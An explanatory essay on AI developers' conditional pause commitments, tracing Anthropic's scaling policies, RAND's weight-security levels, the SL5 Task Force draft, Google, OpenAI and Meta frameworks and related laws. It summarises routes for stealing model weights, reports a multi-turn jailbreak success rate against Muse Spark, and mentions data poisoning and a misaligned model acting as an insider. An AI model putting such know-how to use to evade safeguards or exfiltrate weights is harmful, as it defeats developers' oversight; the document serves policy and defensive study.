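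Commenters on Hubinger's post objected to the blank tiers. One wanted a policy to say that developers who could not estimate the risk should pause until they could, and warned that a "blank map is not blank territory". Another worried that people were defending an ideal policy while policymakers were looking at a much weaker one. Hubinger shared some of that concern, but saw it as a reason to campaign for better policies.

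In *We're Not Ready* (2023), Holden Karnofsky, who later wrote the Carnegie primer on if-then commitments, said that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause AI development immediately. But he worried that a campaign for an immediate pause might lead to a partial one instead, in which some countries stopped and others didn't, or large training runs stopped while better methods and more chips accumulated. Progress could then be extremely fast when the pause ended. He disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

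A conditional pause could attract people who disagreed about the danger. People who think dangerous models are decades away can accept a rule that applies only to dangerous models, as can people who expect the safeguards to be ready in time. Karnofsky hoped this agreement would make regulation easier to pass. He said that company policies were not enough and that regulation should almost certainly be stricter than companies' own rules.

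This is a good argument for getting people to sign up, but it doesn't show that they would still agree once the condition was met. Those who expected the rule never to apply would have the most reason to abandon it if it did. In a podcast in October 2023, while explaining the policy, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that pausing indefinitely or for a set period "doesn't make much sense to me".

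In *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, Siméon Campos (2023) compared the policies with practice in other dangerous industries. American nuclear regulators require a reactor design to keep the chance of core damage below about one in 10,000 a year. Anthropic had written that an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to survive on its own in the real world, which might mean a chance of one in ten or one in a thousand. Campos argued that without a number, outsiders could not tell whether a company had broken its promise or merely been unlucky.

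Campos also attacked what he called the "white knight clause", which lets a company race ahead because it considers itself safer than its rivals. Every leading AI company could make that claim. He acknowledged that Anthropic had included only a weakened version, and was more worried that ARC Evals was offering the idea to other developers. He wanted companies to rename their policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and to state plainly that they were not a basis for law.

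Hubinger agreed that the existing policies were insufficient. He thought the main question was whether adopting them would make better regulation easier to pass later, and he expected many chances to pass it as AI became more important to the economy. California's power to fine developers that break their own frameworks is a small step toward such regulation.

The remaining objection is that a rule commits its author to nothing if the author can rewrite it. Greenblatt partly answered this by arguing that publishing a policy makes it harder to weaken safety later, because people can see the change and complain. He expected the Long-Term Benefit Trust, ARC Evals and some of Anthropic's own staff to hold the company to its commitments. This seems right, but it makes the strength of the rule depend on people who are willing to object. Habryka feared there would be fewer such people each year,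 as more safety researchers took jobs at AI companies or came to depend on good relations with them.

Habryka would have preferred to ask companies for "Conditional Pause Commitments", which would simply list the conditions for stopping and restarting. Greenblatt put the chance that Anthropic would specify tests and some safeguards for ASL-4 within two years at about 60 percent, assuming no model reached ASL-3 first. Habryka roughly agreed, but the other 40 percent troubled him. In that case, the policy would have won Anthropic the support of safety advocates, and the company would never have specified the missing tests and safeguards.

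Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause. Karnofsky defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise its policy, but conceded that it had been easy to get the impression that the policy was a binding promise.

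## 2024: security against state theft is judged out of reach

Anthropic's 2023 guess at ASL-4 security did not specify what it would take to stop a state from stealing a model. RAND (2024) answered this in detail in *Securing AI Model Weights*, which lists the ways someone might steal a model and describes five levels of protection. Nobody could yet reach the highest level, so a company that required it would know what safeguard it needed but be unable to put it in place.

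### How RAND drew up its levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and six government officials who specialised in information security. It also reviewed academic papers, official guidance and reports of past break-ins.

It began by sorting attackers into five classes according to the people, time and money behind a single operation. Each class can do everything the weaker classes can. The third class also includes insiders, who may have little money or hacking skill but already have access.

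RAND then listed 38 "attack vectors", or ways an attacker could get at the weights. They include exploiting out-of-date software, stealing passwords, breaking into buildings, tampering with suppliers' products, and bribing or extorting staff. RAND included a vector if it found evidence that someone had used it against a real system. It also included a few that several experts vouched for based on secret cases, or that most of the experts who commented thought were new but likely. RAND warned that a single open vector is usually enough to compromise a company's security.

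Next, the experts estimated how likely each class of attacker was to succeed by each route against an average technology company with only basic security. For example, they gave a crime syndicate less than a 20 percent chance of planting its own candidate in a job at the company. A standard operation by a leading state had a 40 to 60 percent chance, and a top-priority one more than 80 percent. RAND assigned protection against each route to the lowest security level whose attackers had more than a 20 percent chance of success, so defences against planted candidates start at the fourth level. Eight of the 38 routes were open to states but not to criminals or insiders.

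These numbers are rough because RAND estimated where expert opinion was centred instead of calculating averages, and the experts agreed much more about criminals than about states. RAND also thought it might be underestimating the threat, partly because most operations by the best-resourced states never become public.

Each security level (SL) corresponds to one class of attacker.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough scale of one operation |
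|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million, or one employee with access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading states | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus state resources |
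| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion, plus access built up over decades |

The most capable states can run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 is meant to stop, but only a handful of the kind SL5 is meant to stop. RAND defined the first four levels as systems that can "likely" thwart their attackers. SL5 requires only a plausible claim that the system would thwart most of its attackers.

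### What SL4 and SL5 demand

The lower levels are largely good corporate practice, such as prompt software updates, strong authentication and outside teams that attempt break-ins. SL3 adds strict limits on who can handle the weights. RAND suggested letting no more than 20 people copy them.

At SL4, a company keeps its weights in separate, protected setups, which standard cloud services probably cannot provide, and uses hardware to limit how much data can leave. RAND's example was a limit of 5 percent of the model's size per year. At that rate, a thief would need 20 years to copy the whole model, or two years to copy a compressed or partial version a tenth of the size. RAND advised leaving a large margin in such limits. SL4 also calls for a security team of about 100 people with the power to veto product decisions, and for checks on the company's investors.

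At SL5, the company keeps the weights on a network with no outside connection, except when it is running the model for users. For that use, RAND proposed a sealed, tamper-proof device that could run or fine-tune a model but never output its weights. Armed guards protect the site, and nobody works on the system alone. Software and hardware come from the company itself or from exceptionally trustworthy suppliers. If a product breaks, the company leaves it broken rather than connect an outside device to the isolated network to fix it.

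RAND wanted eight independent layers of defence at SL5, each strong enough to hold if all the others failed. It wanted four at SL4 and two at SL3.

### The verdict on SL5

RAND judged SL5 out of reach because it did not believe that off-the-shelf products and standard industry practice could defend an internet-connected system against a determined and capable state. Several of the SL5 measures would first have to be developed. RAND knew of no existing version of the sealed device, for example, and listed unanswered questions about its design, such as how many chips could train a model together without exposing the model's weights.

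RAND said it had left out measures that needed novel research or might turn out to be unworkable, so its verdict was mainly about engineering that nobody had done. But there are so many open questions about the sealed device that the engineering is hard to distinguish from research.

RAND expected a company to need government help, which could include recommending trustworthy suppliers and advising on how to protect the device from physical attack. RAND wanted protection equivalent to what the United States requires for its most sensitive classified information, but did not think a company needed formal government accreditation.

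RAND gave no date by which SL5 might become possible, saying only that some of the work "may require years". The forum post *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* estimates that it would take perhaps five years of research and development, with massive investment.

RAND's experts disagreed about the top levels more than these conclusions suggest. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could be much of an obstacle to a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about whether a company had to restrict access to the weights to a few dozen people or fewer, and whether limits on outgoing data worked at all. The most controversial measures were those that would most reduce productivity and collaboration.

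### Why the security has to come before the model

Security against theft has to be in place before training, as Anthropic's 2023 policy recognised, whereas filters against misuse aren't needed until release. A thief can take the finished weights as soon as training ends.

Theft is also permanent, because a company can repair a filter that fails but has no way to recall a stolen copy of the weights. OpenAI reportedly spent $78 million training GPT-4, but RAND estimated that someone with the weights could run such a model for less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

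A policy that requires SL5 for some capability therefore limits training. The company needs the buildings, chips and vetted staff before it trains any model that might have the capability, and if it lacks them, it can comply only by not training the model.

RAND did not recommend halting AI development when no adequate safeguard exists. It said its security levels only match protective measures to the attackers they would probably stop, and do not specify how much security a given model needs. A halt would have to come from a company or government that made one of the levels a requirement. Google DeepMind later adopted parts of the scale, in softer language.

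A company that wants to avoid a halt has to start constructing secure buildings years ahead, when it has the least evidence that it will need them. RAND advised any organisation that might have to move up several security levels within a few years to identify the slowest measures and begin them early.

### A plan to have SL5 ready by 2028 or 2029

The SL5 Task Force, founded in March 2025, is a non-profit effort to do that early work for the whole industry. Its goal, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, is to give American AI companies the option of reaching SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. If a company's policy suddenly required SL5, this preparation would shorten the halt from years to about six months at most.

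The institute, which hosts the task force, thinks that on the current path AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is the task force's first draft standard, dated March 2026 and released publicly in May. Its 43 controls, in ten families, modify an existing catalogue of US government security controls. It aims at SL5 by 2028 or 2029. OpenAI's head of security, Anthropic's deputy head of security and a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency contributed, though the task force notes that this doesn't mean they endorse everything in it.

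The draft covers only the items that take longest, beginning with buildings. Anyone using the protected models would work in rooms built to an applicable subset of the rules that American intelligence agencies use for classified material. In such rooms, the walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, shielding stops radio signals from leaking out, and staff enter through pairs of interlocking doors. Much of this is hard to add to a finished data centre.

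The draft's requirement for AI chips may be even harder to meet. The chips would have to protect the weights even if an attacker controls the host computer or physically attacks the hardware. Thiergart and colleagues found that Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend on the host computer's processor for part of this protection, and that commercial designs do not try to resist physical attack. New security features take years to develop, so AI companies would have to influence chip makers while a chip is still being designed. Alternatively, a company could restrict its chips to a small set of programs that it has verified cannot leak the weights. It would then not have to wait for chip makers, but its own work would be more complicated.

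The draft has five levels of staff vetting. Only people at the highest level may enter the protected rooms unescorted, and at least two of them must be present. Thiergart and colleagues consider this the closest a private company can get to government security clearances, but don't know whether it is close enough.

The draft could also change how companies train models. Systems that hold the weights would sit in a single building, with a physical limit on how much data could leave. Staff would have to carry larger amounts of data out on encrypted drives. These restrictions might make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centres, although the draft suggests exchanging training updates by hand once a day.

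Another problem is that some of the necessary research is unfinished. Companies bring in huge amounts of outside data, and an attacker could plant material in it that corrupts the model. The draft requires companies to isolate and screen this data, but it also states that no known screening method is reliable against sophisticated attackers and that breakthroughs are needed.

This is useful progress on RAND's outline, and it gives a company that wants SL5 a list of things to start now, though no company has to follow it. The specification is still partial. It has no measures aimed specifically at a misaligned model acting as an insider, and the task force has yet to map most of the ordinary high-security controls that SL5 would also need.

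### Anthropic's moonshot projects

In February 2026, Anthropic published a list of safety goals that included "moonshot" research on unprecedented levels of security. The first goal was to choose and begin one to three projects by April 1. Candidates included a small mock-up of a highly secure research environment, a pilot of continuous staff vetting, and a system that would let Anthropic's own researchers use models without accessing the raw weights.

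It chose two projects, according to Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026), an archive of completed and altered goals. One was the mock-up, which would show what the company's main work would look like under extreme security and how much productivity the company would lose. The other was a way to verify that a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. This would help catch an attacker who had secretly modified a model, but it would not stop anyone from stealing one.

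In May, Anthropic postponed the first phase of the mock-up from May 15 to September 30 so it could put the resources into more ordinary security improvements. It also said early discussions had left it "skeptical that isolated networks are a feasible path forward" within one to two years, by which time powerful AI might exist.

By October, Anthropic was more positive. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that it had built prototype environments, measured how much they reduced productivity, and begun putting some of the necessary controls into production. It planned to run some models in isolated environments soon. The verification prototype was working on live systems, but the company had not focused on the corresponding physical security, "in favor of other work".

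That omission matters because secure buildings are among the slowest items on the task force's list to complete. A prototype network can show that researchers can work in isolation, which was in doubt in May, but it doesn't advance work on the building. Outsiders can also check progress only to a limited extent, because Anthropic removes sensitive details from the public version of its goals.

Missing a moonshot goal would not halt development either. As Williams and Freund note, Anthropic calls its roadmap goals "ambitious but achievable" and says that falling short would reflect poorly on it. The 2023 policy, by contrast, required Anthropic to pause training if it lacked adequate security.

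### How secure the companies are

No developer publishes its level on RAND's scale, so the available assessments are informed guesses. The task force's co-leader estimated in a conference talk, *Security* (Thiergart 2025), that most leading companies were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. A few might have had some SL4 measures, and others were much further behind.

A year later, the essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* put the leading companies broadly at SL3. It credited Anthropic with a few measures closer to SL4, such as allowing only approved software to run and limiting outgoing data. However, Anthropic enforced the data limit in its network, while SL4 requires enforcement in hardware. If both estimates are right, the leading companies gained about half a level in a year and were still two levels short of SL5.

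Even a rating of SL3 may be too high. The essay lists several lapses at Anthropic in the spring of 2026. An unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach the company's Mythos Preview model on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Anthropic also exposed information about that model through a badly configured website system, and published source code for its Claude Code product by mistake. No weights were stolen in these incidents, but RAND's lower security levels are supposed to prevent such mundane failures. SL3 also covers insiders, while Anthropic has excluded sophisticated insiders from its own ASL-3 security standard since May 2025.

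The levels also get harder to reach as attackers improve, because RAND defined them by the attackers they stop. According to the essay, the time between the discovery of a software flaw and a confirmed way of exploiting it fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours in 2026. A company that keeps the same defences can therefore drop a level.

Protecting the weights may not be enough either. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies the same method to the techniques for improving AI systems, and identifies 44 ways to steal them. An employee can pass on a valuable technique in a short conversation, whereas no one can memorise a model's weights. A state that failed to steal a model might therefore get some of what it wanted by learning how to build one.

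### What makes SL5 infeasible

Little on RAND's SL5 list is impossible in principle. SL5 requires a plausible claim to stop most top-priority operations, which is a lower bar than perfect security. Perfect security is probably impossible, and RAND's examples of organisations that had suffered serious breaches include American intelligence agencies, part of the community whose help it thought SL5 would need. The requirement closest to a scientific barrier is screening outside data, which has more to do with sabotage than theft. It is also uncertain whether anyone can secure a long-distance network link against the most capable states, but a company could avoid that problem by training in one place.

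A larger share of the work is impossible for an AI company acting alone. It can put up a building and hire guards, but it can't redesign another firm's chips or search a government's intelligence files for a job applicant's foreign contacts. Existing forms of government help may not suit AI companies either. Thiergart argued that American security clearances take too long for the industry and that many of its technical staff, some of them irreplaceable, are not American citizens. She also thought that dividing information as strictly as secret government programmes do would reduce productivity too much, and that few engineers would agree to move to a remote data centre. On this view, the government would have to develop new forms of help as well as agree to provide them.

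The remaining difficulty is mostly speed and competition. Money is unlikely to be the main obstacle, since investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026. But working in isolation slows research, and a company that accepts the delay alone falls behind its competitors. Anthropic's doubts in May were about what it could do within one to two years, and it postponed the mock-up to spend the resources elsewhere. Both reflect the pressure of a deadline and don't show that isolation is unworkable.

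RAND's verdict also depended on how a company planned to use its model. SL5 was hardest to meet while running the model for users over the internet. A company willing to keep its weights offline could probably meet many of the requirements much sooner.

An SL5 requirement might therefore stop sales without stopping all development. In 2025 Thiergart listed as an open question whether a company could run its models at all under SL5. The 2026 draft allows internal use. It is mainly intended for a company whose models do most of its AI research and are therefore worth more inside the company than as a product. Isolation would cost such a company less revenue, but the most capable models would remain in use where outsiders could see the least of them.

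Anthropic considers it plausible that AI could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams as soon as early 2027, but the task force is aiming for SL5 in 2028 or 2029. On those dates, a policy requiring SL5 for such a system would halt its training for one to three years. Anthropic has no such requirement, and in February 2026 it turned even SL4-like security into an industry-wide recommendation. It aims to complete most of its ordinary security improvements by July 2027, which could be several months after such a system arrives.

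## 2024 and 2025: what other developers and governments wrote for missing safeguards

Anthropic and OpenAI adopted their 2023 policies on their own initiative. In May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that fourteen more companies had promised to write similar ones. According to Williams and Freund, eleven companies had followed Anthropic with their own frameworks by early 2026. The main texts all allow for holding a model back, but they differ widely in how easily the company can avoid doing so.

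### The promise at Seoul

Sixteen organisations agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They included Google, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

A company's framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" unless the company adequately mitigated them. The company could develop and deploy a model further only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below those thresholds. If no mitigation could keep the risk below them, the company committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

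This is the strictest form of conditional requirement. It covers both infeasible and undefined safeguards, since a company cannot apply a mitigation that nobody has designed. It has no exception for competition.

The weakness is that each company sets its own threshold. It may define the threshold by a model's capabilities, an estimate of risk, the safeguards already in place or how it plans to use the model. If a company sets its limit at a 1 percent yearly chance of catastrophe, it also decides whether its safeguards have brought the chance down to 0.9 percent, and an outsider would have great difficulty proving it wrong. The commitments were also voluntary, and the companies reserved the right to change their approach as long as they published their reasons.

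At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, including for help with biological and chemical weapons, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Governments might then have set the thresholds instead of the companies, but Meta and Google used their own in the frameworks they published in February 2025.

### Google's recommended security levels

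Google DeepMind published its first framework four days before the Seoul announcement. Google DeepMind (2024) set thresholds called Critical Capability Levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. If a model came close to a threshold before the safeguards were ready, the company would put deployment or development on hold, or take other steps such as designing more precise tests. Because a halt was only one of the options, the company could comply without stopping.

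Google DeepMind (2025) then added recommended security levels, which it based on RAND's scale. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1 of the document, the company recommends:

| What the model can do | Recommended security |
|---|---|
| Add to the expected harm from weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation on a severe scale | SL2+, which is SL2 with extra protection against insiders and well-funded criminals |
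| Substantially accelerate AI progress | SL3 |
| Fully automate the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | SL4 |

Google adopted the goals of RAND's levels but not the specific measures, and it does not recommend SL5 in any case. It chose lower levels partly because stronger security can hinder innovation. For example, a well-funded state might want a model that greatly helps cyberattackers, but Google thinks that defenders could adapt and that stronger security would probably hinder innovation too much to be justified. If outside estimates that put leading companies at about SL3 are right, the SL4 recommendation was the only one they could not meet in 2026.

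These recommendations do not bind Google. It can accept security below the recommended level if it judges that security adequate, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models, or because the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks. OpenAI's competitor clause requires a public announcement and stronger protection than the rival's, whereas Google only has to match its rivals and doesn't have to announce it.

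Google treats missing deployment safeguards, such as filters and monitoring, separately. It will not release a model outside the company until an internal body finds the remaining risk acceptable. For models that accelerate AI research, high-risk internal uses need the same approval. But Google says it does not require these safeguards for further development, so the lack of a good filter would not stop training. It also allows itself to leave some safeguards undefined until a model reaches the threshold.

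Google counts adequate security among the conditions for further development, so inadequate security could in principle stop training. But its 2026 framework has no instructions for what to do if this condition isn't met, and the earlier language about putting work on hold has been removed.

Google's main defence is that its security recommendations will be "of limited social utility" unless the whole field follows them. A hypothetical example shows why this is a serious argument. Suppose four companies have equally capable models, and a state has an independent 50 percent chance of stealing each one. It then has about a 94 percent chance (1 − 0.5⁴) of stealing at least one. If one company cuts its own risk to 5 percent, the overall chance falls only to 88 percent. If all four do so, it falls to 19 percent. A company that acts alone therefore bears the full cost of its security but does little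 to reduce the public's risk.

The calculation changes if one company is ahead. If nobody else has a comparable model, cutting the risk of theft from 50 percent to 5 percent lowers the risk to everyone by the same amount. The first company to automate its own research would probably have such a lead, at least for a while. Yet this is the threshold where Google insists most strongly that the whole field must act together. The argument is also circular, because a company that waits for its competitors gives them a reason to wait too.

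In 2025 Google announced that Gemini 2.5 Pro had set off its alert for cyberattack capabilities, an early warning that a model is nearing the threshold. Google responded by testing more often and speeding up work on safeguards, and it released the model. Later that year Deep Think, a more powerful version, set off the alert for chemical and biological weapons, and Google released it with extra precautions. Google's rules did not require a halt in either case. Under the 2026 framework, Google may respond to an alert by moving the alert level, provided it judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the threshold.

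### OpenAI's instruction to halt

In April 2025, OpenAI adopted a much plainer instruction, to "halt further development" until it has specified Critical safeguards. Under its 2023 framework, staff could continue any work that made a Critical model safer. The 2025 instruction has no such exception, although OpenAI didn't define "further development" and could presumably argue that safety work doesn't count.

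OpenAI specified no safeguards for the Critical tier. Its appendices have pages of example safeguards, including refusal training, identity checks, monitoring by other AI models and limits on internet access, as well as a list of required security practices, but all of these are for the High tier. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* observed that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. This omission had more force than Anthropic's at ASL-4 because OpenAI's instruction to halt was explicit, so nobody had to infer the consequence.

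The instruction only works if OpenAI recognises in time that a model is Critical, and the threshold for self-improvement shows how hard that could be. A model meets the threshold if it is a superhuman research scientist, which OpenAI calls a leading indicator. A model also meets it by sustaining, for several months, a pace at which a generation's worth of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, perhaps four weeks. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, and a company that relied on it would have continued development for months past the point where it meant to stop.

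It is less clear how OpenAI's competitor clause would affect a halt. The clause lets OpenAI adjust the level of safeguards it requires, but OpenAI has not set a level for Critical. It would first have to specify a standard, and could consider its rivals' behaviour when deciding how demanding to make it.

Competitors can also influence OpenAI's decisions without the clause. When the Safety Advisory Group judges whether safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. This is reasonable, since a safeguard achieves less if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. But OpenAI attached none of the clause's conditions to this judgement, so a rival's carelessness could lead OpenAI to accept weaker safeguards without saying so publicly.

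The people who would enforce a halt are not very independent. OpenAI's leadership appoints the advisory group's members for one-year terms and may accept "any residual risks" itself. The group must make its recommendations as "targeted and non-disruptive" as it can while still reducing the risk. Only the board can overrule the chief executive. OpenAI had to confront these rules in August 2026, when it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical abilities in a forthcoming model.

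### Meta's two frameworks

At first, Meta was nearly as blunt about what each of its three risk tiers required. It would release a moderate-risk model, withhold a high-risk one, and stop developing a critical-risk one (Meta, 2025).

Unlike OpenAI, Meta made the missing safeguard part of the definition of its critical tier. A model was critical only if it would "uniquely enable" an attack scenario that could lead to catastrophe and if Meta could not mitigate the risk. This avoided an undefined standard, because a model was not critical if adequate mitigations existed.

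When a model appeared to reach the tier, Meta would pause and investigate whether any other obstacle remained between the attack scenario and a catastrophe. If there was none, Meta would not resume development until it had identified adequate mitigations. If there was one, Meta would add it to the framework as a new scenario, test the model again, and possibly move the model down to high risk.

Suppose a model could guide a small group through making a biological weapon that the group still had no way to spread. Meta could add a scenario about spreading the weapon, find that the model didn't help with that, and resume development. That is defensible, since an attacker who cannot spread a weapon is much less dangerous. But the threshold could then move up each time a model reached it, as long as Meta's experts could think of another obstacle.

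The word "uniquely" gave Meta another way to avoid halting development. Meta defined a model as uniquely enabling a scenario only if the scenario would not occur without that particular model. If another company had already released something comparable, the scenario could presumably occur anyway, so Meta's model would not be critical. This works much like an escape clause, except that Meta would never have to invoke it or tell anyone.

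Meta promised to protect a critical model from theft only "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable". Under this wording, Meta would not have breached its promise if it had been unable to stop a leading state from stealing the weights.

In *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), Meta announced a replacement framework that it called significantly more rigorous. The new *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* replaces the instruction to stop development of a critical model with "Develop with Mitigations".

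The underlying rule is stricter in some ways, although the change looks like a retreat. Meta may continue developing a critical model only if it has defined, implemented and validated safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. In 2025 it only had to identify such safeguards. A model can also become critical more easily, because continued development now only has to be one that could "substantially contribute" to an attack scenario. The uniqueness test now applies only to risks from deployment. The rules for the critical tier no longer include the procedure for adding scenarios and moving the model to a lower tier.

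The document's summary table is looser, however. It allows development if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", and Meta decides what is acceptable. Meta also kept the qualification about feasible and practicable security.

Meta acknowledged that its critical tier could lead to a de facto halt, although the new label does not suggest this. Protecting a model in that tier would mean restricting access to its weights so severely that the security would be "functionally incompatible with continued active development".

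Meta first made significant use of the new framework at the high tier. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 28, 2026, reported that the Muse Spark model had probably reached high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards. Meta could not rule out that the model would materially contribute to the company's attack scenarios. Meta trained the model to refuse dangerous requests and added systems to detect persistent misuse. It then judged the remaining risk moderate or lower and released the model in its Meta AI assistant.

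The evidence for those safeguards was mixed. The deployed system refused 98 percent of the requests on one test of biological misuse, compared with 75 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. But another AI model that spent several turns trying to talk Muse Spark into breaking Meta's general content rules succeeded 45 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent against GPT-5.4 and 32 percent against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The second test covered all kinds of forbidden content, so it does not measure how easily someone could get help with a weapon. It suggests, though, that a high refusal rate on direct requests is little evidence that a model will resist a patient attacker.

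Muse Spark's release is a fair example of a conditional requirement working when the safeguard exists. Meta found the capability, added protections and released the model. The 2025 framework would probably have permitted this too, despite its label, because it also let Meta reduce a high-risk model to moderate risk. Meta rated the model moderate or lower for cyberattacks and loss of control, so it did not have to work out how its critical tier would apply in practice.

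### The texts side by side

The table covers what each text requires at its highest tier. For Google, that means any Critical Capability Level.

| Text | Trigger | Required safeguard | Consequence if missing | Escape clause | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Severe risk at a threshold the company sets | Whatever keeps risk below the threshold | No development or deployment | None, but the company may change its approach | The company |
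| Google, 2026 | Model reaches a Critical Capability Level | SL2+ to SL4, or other security Google judges adequate; deployment safeguards before release | No release; no explicit halt to development | Security that matches other companies' can be enough | An unnamed internal body |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Model reaches a Critical threshold | Safeguards and security to a Critical standard, not yet specified | Halt further development | May lower safeguards if a rival lacks comparable ones, with conditions | Chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse |
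| Meta, 2025 | Model uniquely enables an attack scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Mitigations that reduce risk to moderate | Stop development | No separate clause, but a rival's model could keep Meta's from counting as unique | A leadership team |
| Meta, 2026 | Development could substantially contribute to an attack scenario, or deployment would uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk | Validated safeguards that reduce risk to moderate or lower | No further development | None in the rules for the tier | Chief AI Officer or Director of Alignment and Risk |

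The companies that wrote the clearest instructions to stop also kept the most discretion over when those instructions would apply. OpenAI could rewrite its document before any model reached the Critical level, and Meta could reclassify the model. Google had promised less, so it had less need for such discretion.

Some of the similarities come from borrowing, which can spread exceptions as easily as good rules. OpenAI acknowledged that Meta's framework had partly informed its criteria for which risks to track, and that its reports on capabilities and safeguards paralleled Anthropic's. By then, Anthropic also had a clause about competitors.

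### What the law adds

Williams and Freund describe company frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Of the three, only the European rules come close to requiring a developer to stop when a safeguard is missing.

California's law, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, so a developer that promised to halt and then carried on would risk a fine. But the developer could amend the promise before resuming training, and the law allows it 30 days to publish a material change and the justification for it.

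The law may also discourage strict wording, because it penalises a company for breaking its framework but not for writing a weak one. OpenAI could break its instruction to halt by continuing to train a model, whereas Google can comply with its security rule by deciding that its security is adequate, so a cautious lawyer would prefer Google's wording.

Anthropic has dealt with this by publishing a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to meet its legal obligations, as Williams and Freund note. Having separate documents could be sensible, since a legal filing and a statement of safety goals have different purposes. It also means a company's most ambitious promises may not be in the document regulators enforce.

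New York's legislature originally went further than California. The RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 would have banned developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, though not from training one. The version that the governor agreed to in December dropped this ban and followed California's approach of publication and compliance.

The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models. Companies that sign it agree to continue developing, selling or using a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. Otherwise, they must first make the risks acceptable, which can mean keeping the model off the market. This is close to what the same companies promised at Seoul and has the same weakness, because each company writes its own criteria for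 acceptable risk and can revise them.

The difference is that an outside regulator can disagree with the developer. The AI Act obliges developers of these models to assess and reduce severe risks whether or not they sign the Code, which Meta declined to do in 2025. The European Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model and fine it for refusing. But these powers cover only the European market, so a developer that lost access to it could still train the model and sell it elsewhere.

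## October 2024 to early 2026: Anthropic meets one tier and nears the next

None of these legal duties applied yet in May 2025, when Anthropic first released a model under its ASL-3 safeguards. Only the company's own policy could have stopped the release, and Anthropic had revised that policy three times in the previous eight months. It did not have to halt because it finished the ASL-3 safeguards before it was sure it needed them. Anthropic still had not defined the ASL-4 safeguards, and by February 2026 it found it hard to show that its newest model was below the next threshold for AI research.

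### Version 2.0 and the promise about ASL-4

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on October 15, 2024. The 2023 version had used ASLs to describe both models and their protections. Version 2.0 used them only for the protections, and a separate list of capability thresholds determined which protections a model needed.

The list had two thresholds. A model would reach the weapons threshold if it could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It would reach the AI research threshold if it could either do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic or dramatically speed up AI progress. A model's early ability to survive and copy itself, which would have triggered ASL-3 in 2023, no longer triggered any safeguards. Anthropic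 replaced it with a "checkpoint", the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would run more tests on it and speed up preparations.

Anthropic also changed its 2023 promise to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. It now promised to add ASL-4 capability thresholds to the policy, and to test any ASL-3 model against these "forthcoming" thresholds before deploying it. It set no date for specifying the ASL-4 safeguards.

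The new version detailed what Anthropic would do if it lacked a required ASL-3 safeguard. The company could use interim measures that gave the same assurance, such as blocking some of the model's answers or keeping the weights on an isolated network. If those failed, it would withdraw the model or delete the weights. It would also pause training of any equally or more capable model until ASL-3 security was ready. These instructions covered only ASL-3, whereas the 2023 policy had also required a halt at levels that were still undefined.

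A footnote extended the escape clause well beyond the extreme emergencies it had covered in 2023. Anthropic could now lower the required safeguards if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so posed "a serious risk for the world". Anthropic reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. A year earlier it had taken nearly the opposite view, that other developers' dangerous models would not make its own acceptable.

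To use the clause, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall level of risk and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate. The clause did not require Anthropic to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's, a condition OpenAI included in its own clause six months later.

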